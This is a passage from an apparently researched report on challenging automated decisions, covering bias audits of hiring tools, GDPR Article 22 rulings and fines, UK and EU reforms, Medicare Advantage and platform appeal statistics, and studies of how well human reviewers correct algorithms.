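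Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

The auditor flags the decision if the change moves the applicant across the pass mark. In one case, a woman scored 28.1 and was rejected, but the altered version of her application scored 66.3, enough to pass. Huang and Grote would let Kenji rely on this kind of counterfactual, and it gives the woman far better grounds for a challenge than a table of impact ratios. The accompanying explanation is weaker. It attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only about 21.5 of the 38 points she lost, because they come from a simpler model that only approximates the tool.

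Barach built a stand-in for a hiring tool from American census data on income. Among 14,653 test records, about 130 people (0.9%) missed a pass because of their protected characteristics. An auditor who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these people, while choosing files by group membership found 6%. Checking the largest shifts first greatly reduces the work for a regulator or personnel department with few reviewers, but finding 80% of the affected people meant reviewing about a third of all the files.

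When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8, because education and working hours also differ between men and women in the data. The tool gives men an average of 7.5 points more than the baseline, a figure that needs checking because a baseline that treats everyone as a member of the favoured group should leave nobody much above it. Barach has not tried the method on a commercial hiring tool.

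Per-decision auditing does not find errors unrelated to protected characteristics. It would miss the error in Martin's refusal, because changing her sex or race would not remove the other woman's court judgment from her file. Barach suggests sending flagged rejections to a human reviewer before they become final, which would help people who never learn they had anything to contest.

### Access, independence and pay

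To run each application twice, auditors need access to the tool, which they often lack. Most employers rent their software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how the system works. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the difficulties they met.

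The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, but they can't tell whether it never failed one or its clients did not publish the failures.

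The best evidence on how pay affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

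A city could run bias audits the same way, with employers paying fees into a common fund and the regulator choosing the auditor. Checking an auditor's work would be harder than putting a second probe in a chimney, because the regulator would need the applicants' records and access to the tool.

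## Article 22 of the GDPR in use

New York's audit law gives a rejected candidate no appeal. European law has relied more on individual rights. It has limited fully automated decisions about people for decades, and since 2018 Article 22 of the GDPR has let many people subject to such decisions demand that a human reconsider them. Article 22's record is the closest we have to a long-term test of a special right to contest these decisions.

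### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. That law was strictest with judges, who could not base any assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Officials and companies could use a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People also had a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

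In 1995 an EU directive extended the idea to every member state. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal traits, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for decisions authorised by law and for contracts. A company could use the contract exception if it granted the person's request or let her put her point of view.

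People rarely relied on Article 15, and a German case of 2014 helps explain why. A lender at first refused a woman car finance because SCHUFA, a credit bureau with records on most adults in Germany, had given it wrong information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. The Federal Court of Justice held that she could see the data but not the formula, which was a trade secret. The lender did not know the formula, but the court held that a score was not an automated decision if a person at the lender still had to decide.

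### What the article covers

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect her. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The second category is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples. Article 22 clearly covers Martin's refusal, but it does not cover most targeted advertising.

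An organisation may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Martin's lender would probably rely on the contract exception, so she could send in proof that the court judgment belongs to someone else and ask for a person to look at it. The GDPR gives the lender a month to tell her what it has done about her request, or up to three months if the request is complex. But the reviewer need not be independent of the lender.

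These rights do not automatically apply to decisions that a law authorises, which matters most for benefits. The national law has to supply its own safeguards, which differ between countries. Germany, for instance, lets an office issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. The foster carers in the earlier example, whose allowance the software counted as wages, would depend on the safeguards their own legislators had provided.

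### A ban, or a right that someone must claim

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 restricts automated decisions when nobody objects. It gives people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, where most other rights depend on someone asking. If Article 22 works the same way, a lender could automate every loan refusal until an applicant complained.

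The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions rather than as a right to object. One of their arguments was that the consent exception would be nearly pointless if the article were only a right to object, because a person who has consented to a decision is not objecting to it.

The difference in staff time can be large. Suppose Martin's lender refuses 60,000 applicants a year and each review takes half an hour. If the law bans automated refusals and no exception applies, staff must review every refusal before it goes out, which takes 30,000 hours a year, the work of about 19 full-time employees. If staff only have to review the refusals that people contest, and 1% of refused applicants contest, the reviews take 300 hours.

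In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice settled that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. But the lender's costs still depend on the contract exception, which allows automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. If "necessary" means that only software could do the job, hardly any lender qualifies, because people decided on loans for centuries. If it means only that automation is a reasonable way to handle the volume, most online lenders do. The 2017 guidelines are closer to the strict meaning, although they say a company with tens of thousands of applicants for one job might need software to sort them.

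### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

The 2023 case, C-634/21, concerned a woman the judgment calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA had sent it a negative report. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

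The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the decision before a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision under Article 22. According to the Wiesbaden judges, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close the gap that the German ruling of 2014 had left open. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to give OQ an explanation would fall on the bank, which could not provide one, instead of on SCHUFA, which could.

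The ruling brought credit bureaus within Article 22, so a bureau now needs its own exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it must rely on consent or a national law. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether an existing German statute on scoring qualified.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A bureau might send the same score to one lender that rejects every applicant below a fixed cutoff and to another that uses it as one of twenty factors. Sending it to the first lender would probably count as a decision and sending it to the second might not, although the bureau did the same thing both times and may not know how its customers use its scores.

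The judgment would help Martin less than it helped OQ, because in Martin's case the lender's own software did the scoring. Under a separate article of the GDPR, she could require the credit reference company to correct its false entry, but she would have to contest the refusal with the lender.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the reasons behind a score

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, not in Article 22, so lawyers argued about whether the right existed. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the Court of Justice decided what that means in case C-203/22.

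A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had not told her enough, and the ruling became final. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, and CK went to court again.

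The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The formula alone is not enough, because most people could not use it, and neither is a technical account of every step. The Court suggested that the company might show how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. A company could pick an unhelpful change to report, as in the earlier example of a bank with a stale car loan on file, but Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their data. With both the explanation and the data, Martin could find the judgment and see that it had caused her application to fail.

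Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrecy, which Austrian law generally accepted as a ground for refusing access. The Court rejected such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against access in each case. The Court also treated the explanation as the means of exercising the right to contest a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but not a right to contest.

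National courts have since applied the ruling. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

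Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought the best-known cases about work. Most of them worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because both companies based their European operations there. A British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported them. Uber had accused some of the drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. Others wanted to know how the companies' software allocated trips, set fares and scored drivers.

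In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court largely sided with Uber. Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. The court accepted this and found that Article 22 did not apply. It ruled against Ola on the same question because Ola's software deducted penalties from drivers' fares without anyone checking.

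In April 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal overturned much of the lower court's ruling. It found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown that the employees knew enough to judge the software's findings. It also treated Uber's trip allocation and fare setting as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. The court ordered Uber and Ola to explain several of their automated systems. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not fully complying.

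### When a person's involvement is real

The central issue in the Uber case was a weakness in Article 22. An organisation can avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that person does. Under the 2017 guidelines, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture.

Austria's public employment service developed software to sort jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, which would influence how much help each of them got. The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December because human advisers would make the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court overturned the lower court's ruling and sent the case back to determine how strongly the advisers would rely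 on the software's grouping.

In the Uber case, the Austrian case and the SCHUFA litigation, an early ruling accepted the human's role at face value and a higher court later examined it more closely. This trend is encouraging for people who sue, but nobody knows how many organisations avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm", because those decisions seldom reach a court.

If a single employee at Martin's lender had to approve all 60,000 refusals in a working year of 1,600 hours, each refusal would get 96 seconds, hardly enough to open a court record and compare two addresses. In a draft published for consultation in March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority proposed that reviewers must not only be present but also have real authority to overrule the software, and must use it when a case calls for it.

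### Fines, and what regulators punished

In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, published a review by Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on the GDPR's rules for automated decisions. They found that authorities checked staff training and lines of reporting, not just whether a human was formally involved. Where a system fell outside Article 22, authorities often applied the GDPR's general rules on fairness, transparency and lawfulness instead. Because the total included guidance, the number of actual disputes was smaller, even though the law covered the whole European Union.

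Several fines have followed, most of them modest. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit record and a regular high income. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing. Both regulators fined the companies for failing to give proper reasons when customers asked for them, but left them free to automate the decisions.

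In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million over its treatment of riders, including automated decisions about them. The authority began investigating after the press reported that the company had sent an automatic message closing the account of a rider who had died in a road accident. It had already fined the company €2.6 million in 2021, partly over automated management of riders.

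The largest case is the Dutch authority's decision against Uber in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or for low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that this broke the ban on fully automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has stopped. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the violation to the "complete absence of human intervention".

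Uber has appealed and disputes the regulator's account, saying that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A court may yet reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

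### Who complains, and how long it takes

The leading cases began with individuals, usually with an organisation behind them if their work was at stake:

| Who complained | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ, a loan applicant in Germany | The regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020 | The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 | Three and a half years, after which the case went back to the German court |
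| CK, a phone customer in Austria | She won a final ruling on disclosure in October 2019 | The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 | More than five years after she had won |
| Uber and Ola drivers, with a union | They sued in Amsterdam in 2020 | The appeal court ruled in April 2023 | Nearly three years |
| 171 Uber drivers in France, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme | The association complained in 2020 | The Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026 | Six years, with an appeal pending |

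The drivers in France had no quick route available. The Ligue, a human rights association, complained to the French regulator, but the Dutch authority had to lead the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines against Uber of €10 million in 2023 over the information it gave drivers and €290 million in 2024 over sending their data to the United States.

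These disputes set legal precedents, so they took longer than an ordinary complaint would. If a bank agrees to reconsider its decision, there is no court judgment, and the case could end within the month the GDPR allows. But CK's litigation was over a phone contract worth 120 euros a year. If applicants have to expect litigation on that scale, only people with unusual persistence or outside support can use the right.

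### Britain's permission in place of a ban

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, a change Rijo dates to 5 February 2026. Organisations in the UK may now leave significant decisions to software even if none of the three exceptions applies, though restrictions remain for sensitive data.

In return, safeguards apply to all such decisions, whatever their legal basis. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may make regulations about what that phrase covers.

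Britain therefore dropped most of the ban and kept the individual's right, which is close to the reverse of India's choice. The change would make little difference to Martin, who could still send in her proof and ask for a person to review her case. It matters more to people who never complain. Under the old law, a regulator could act against a firm for letting software decide without a valid exception. Now it has to find a fault in the safeguards. An applicant who doesn't know her file is wrong won't ask for a review, and she has lost a rule that protected her without her asking.

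### The EU's own amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar but smaller change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of three conditions under which an organisation may take them. These match the present exceptions, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Most online lenders would then be safe from the strict reading of "necessary", and Martin's lender would plan for 300 hours of review instead of 30,000.

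National governments, which have to agree on the text in the Council of the European Union, at first resisted the change to Article 22. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), published on 20 February, removed it. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council's chair brought part of the change back. According to the Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), the revised text kept a ban with limited exceptions and the wording on a right, and left the exceptions unchanged. The Commission's point about contracts moved to recital 38 of the preamble.

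In the version it circulated in May, the Council of the European Union (2026) stated that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a person could also take it. It added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

| | Starting rule | Decisions for a contract | Right to a human and to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
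| GDPR since 2018 | Ban with three exceptions | Automation must be "necessary", which regulators read strictly | For contract and consent; otherwise national law sets the safeguards |
| UK since February 2026 | Allowed, with limits for sensitive data | No special condition | For every significant automated decision |
| Commission, November 2025 | Allowed on three conditions | Allowed even if a person could decide | As in the GDPR |
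| Council text, May 2026 | Ban with three exceptions | As the Commission proposed, but only in the preamble | As in the GDPR |

Moving the point to the preamble makes a legal difference, though perhaps a small one. Judges can use a preamble to interpret the articles but not to override them, so a court could still hold that a particular lender did not need to automate. But most companies would read recital 38 as permission, and a regulator would hesitate to fine them for relying on it.

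The governments adopted their common position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's (2026) *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The dispute was mainly about matters other than Article 22, such as cookies, pseudonymised data and the training of AI. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* also concentrates on these and reports no change to Article 22. If the October position kept the May wording, it retains the ban but softens it in the preamble. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions cannot negotiate until then, so the present article will apply for some time yet.

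PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have been different under the Commission's text. That is probably true of the first finding, since Uber could have argued that its contract with drivers allowed automatic suspension. It would still have needed to offer drivers a human review and inform them properly. The regulator found that it did not inform them, so some penalty would have been likely under either text.

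### Why there are so few cases

People may seldom use a right because they don't know about it, because it is too narrow or too weak, or because it has already deterred organisations from treating them badly. There is some evidence for each explanation.

Ignorance certainly accounts for part of it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports a survey for the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five people did not know they could ask for human intervention when a system decides about them. Even someone who knows about the right has to find out that software made the decision, which a refusal letter may not make obvious.

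The article's narrow scope explains more of the shortage of cases. An organisation can avoid the article by involving a human who contributes little to the decision, and until 2023 a credit bureau could avoid it by leaving the final step to a bank. Courts have now partly restricted both practices, so if narrow scope was the main cause, the number of cases should rise. The increase in rulings since 2025 fits that prediction, although four or five decisions in two years are too few to establish it.

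Deterrence is harder to see, because there is no record of the systems that companies decided not to launch. Uber did end its automatic suspensions by 2022, after drivers had complained and gone to court, but the Italian authority found Foodinho at fault twice in three years. The incentives also depend on whether the law requires a person to review every refusal or only the contested ones. If a full-time reviewer costs Martin's lender €60,000 a year, checking every refusal costs about €1.1 million, and even paying a fine as large as Hamburg's every year would be cheaper. Reviewing only the contested refusals costs about €11,000, so a yearly chance of about 2.3% of receiving such a fine would make it worthwhile. Fines could plausibly deter a lender from ignoring the people who contest its decisions, but they are unlikely to make it check the rest. The calculation is different for the largest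 companies, because the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, which was about €1.8 billion for Uber.

The chance of a fine seems to be low. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land, although many of those cases will have been minor or unfounded. As in New York, little enforcement is poor evidence of compliance. A regulator could test the deterrent effect by checking how often reviewers at a random sample of lenders overturn refusals.

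Article 22 has been weak as an individual right. People who won usually got information, and only years later. The most effective use of Article 22 so far has been as a rule about how a company may run its system, enforced by a regulator with a large fine. The Dutch authority did not have to establish that any particular driver was innocent of fraud. In that respect the article worked like the duties on institutions that its critics prefer, and a strict ban on fully automated decisions could survive without an individual right to contest them. But the regulator's case came from 171 drivers who had lost their income and an association that knew where to send their complaint. The fine goes to the Dutch state, and any driver who wants compensation has to bring a separate claim.

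## How often people appeal, and what their wins change

Disputes under Article 22 have been too rare to show how often people contest decisions when they can. American health insurers and European online platforms handle far more appeals and have to report them. Humans made many of the contested decisions, with or without software, so the figures describe appeals in general more than appeals against automated decisions.

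### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. About 33 million members get their cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The insurer receives a fixed sum per person, so it gains when it spends less on care. It can also require people to get its approval before expensive treatment.

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, wholly or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. So out of every 100 refusals, about 9 were reversed at least in part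 and about 88 stood because nobody appealed. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals it reconsidered. Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, reversed 51%, and its patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals.

Patients win even more often when they appeal refusals of a place in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They refused 12% of requests, patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered on appeal. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. UnitedHealth itself reversed 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light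 on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

An insurer can lose nearly every appeal and still save money. If it refuses 1,000 nursing-facility stays and appeals follow the June 2024 pattern, patients appeal 180 refusals and win 171, so 829 refusals stand. An earlier report by the watchdog, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), gives original Medicare's average 2018 payment as $11,592 for a nursing-facility stay and $3,089 for care at home. At those prices, the insurer saves about $7 million if all 829 patients go home with home care. The 171 reversals cost it little more than approving those requests at once would have.

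### The lawsuit over nH Predict

naviHealth also built nH Predict, software that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she will need. In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued UnitedHealth on behalf of everyone in the same position.

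The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter also describes internal documents in which naviHealth set staff a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software predicted.

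The "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to the software comes from the lawsuit and covers only the refusals that patients appealed. The 0.2% is also hard to compare with the inspector general's 18%. The inspector general counted refusals to admit patients, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for care that had already begun. The inspector general's summary also does not mention nH Predict.

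UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, much as it overrode Charles Riegel's claim over his catheter. But he let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its own contracts, which said that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board assessed it (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

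Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole group, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The two sides are also arguing about money. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes part of the loss as a "price premium", meaning that customers overpaid for cover they did not fully get.

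### What a reversal rate leaves out

The people who appeal may differ from those who don't, as in the invented welfare office, so a reversal rate doesn't measure the error rate among uncontested refusals.

The possible range is very wide. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and r the share of those that the institution reverses. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the share of all refusals that are wrong lies between

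ar and ar + (1 − a)

KFF's figures for 2024 give a range of 9.3% to 97.8%. The lower figure assumes that none of the people who didn't appeal had a good case, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did.

To narrow the range of possible error rates, someone has to check refusals that nobody appealed. For the 2022 report, the inspector general's staff drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They excluded some ineligible cases and had coding experts and doctors review the rest. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed refusals in 2014 to 2016, so using that figure as the error rate for all refusals would have overestimated it nearly sixfold.

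The two percentages measure different things. The reviewers asked whether the insurer should have approved the request based on the documents it had, while an appeal often brings in new documents. Of every 100 refusals in the sample, 13 were wrong, and the insurers had reversed about 3 of those within three months, mostly after an appeal. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that insurers reversed at least 6 of every 100 refusals on appeal. If both figures are right, about half of the successful appeals overturned refusals that were defensible when the insurer made them. This estimate is rough because it combines one week's sample from 15 insurers with a year's figures from all of them, and some reversals took longer than three months.

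ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reported that the insurers' trade association said the findings gave a misleading impression, because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If 13% of the remaining 5% were wrongly refused, wrong refusals would be about 0.65% of all requests. But at the same 13% error rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests in 2024, and the 2019 sample suggests that appeals correct fewer than a quarter of such errors within three months.

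### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform, and then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms make billions of these decisions, so users contest only a small fraction.

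Far fewer disputes go to bodies outside the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others, recorded more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It made 10,285 decisions and found for the user in about 88% of them. But it decided 7,378 of those cases for the user by default, because the platform had not supplied the disputed post or other material. In the 2,907 cases where it could examine the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

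People who had lost their accounts fared worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the Centre received the relevant material in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those, well below the rate for other disputes. The platforms did not choose at random which cases to document, so the 35% may not apply to the rest.

The decisions don't bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses figures from User Rights, a Berlin body where some of them work. TikTok handled almost 90% of cases as User Rights had recommended, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about 13%. In October 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Meta had carried out about 100 of the Appeals Centre's decisions against it, or about half of those it had replied to. The count left out decisions that Meta had ignored.

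The Act also offers a way around the selection problem. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, including its precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules). *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) sets out these duties, which also cover how the indicators are calculated. A platform that checked a random sample of its removals could report its precision in a way that did not depend on who complained. Outsiders would want to know who had checked the sample, for the same reasons they distrust audits an employer pays for.

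### Who appeals, and what stops the rest

Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured Americans, 69% of those whose insurer had denied a claim did not know they had a right to appeal, and 85% had not filed a formal appeal. For some who do know, an appeal takes too long. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average. In the inspector general's sample, a woman with endometrial cancer waited five extra weeks for a scan even though her doctor appealed and won.

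Extra steps also deter people from appealing. In 2013 the British government began requiring benefit claimants to ask for an internal reconsideration before they could go to a tribunal. Appeals to social security tribunals fell from about 500,000 in 2012–13 to fewer than 150,000 two years later. The government had also slowed its reassessments of disabled claimants, which left fewer decisions to appeal, so it is unclear exactly how much of the fall the new step caused.

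The best trials of notice and help concern courts. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in *Science* in 2020 that a clearer summons form in New York City cut the number of people who missed a court date by 13%, and that text reminders cut it by 21%. In Boston, James Greiner and Andrea Matthews sent plainly written letters to people sued by debt collectors, and more of them responded to the claim. Both trials suggest that some people who don't respond or appear have misunderstood the paperwork rather than decided to give up.

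Legal help had less effect in a trial by Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak. Harvard law students offered to represent randomly chosen people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer made no clear difference to whether people won, and it slowed their cases down. But everyone in the trial had already asked for help, and many who got no offer could find another representative, so the result is weak evidence about people who never appeal.

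Medicare Advantage comes closest to automatic appeal. If an insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient doing anything. Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no automatic outside medical review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) shows that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The 67% comes from a different dataset than the 2024 figure, so it doesn't show that patients have become less successful since then.

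KFF reports the inspector general's suggestion that automatic review makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the patients and treatments also differ between the three schemes. Patients still have to make the first appeal themselves, and nearly nine in ten do not. Lawmakers could move the automatic step earlier, for instance by sending a random 2% of unchallenged refusals to the independent reviewer. That would correct some errors affecting people who never appeal, and would also measure how common those errors are.

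### How well human reviewers correct software

A right to human review helps only if the reviewer can spot mistakes. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and misjudge both their own accuracy and the software's. In Green's experiments with Yiling Chen, people who predicted defendants' behaviour or loan repayment did better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but usually worse than the algorithm alone.

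More recent research is mostly consistent with this. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, as most appeals do. When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two tended to help.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and many were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. A few reviewers can therefore be very good even when the average across all reviewers is poor.

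Two other studies also suggest that information is what matters. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave wrong risk scores to staff who screen reports of child neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could read the report and the family's records themselves.

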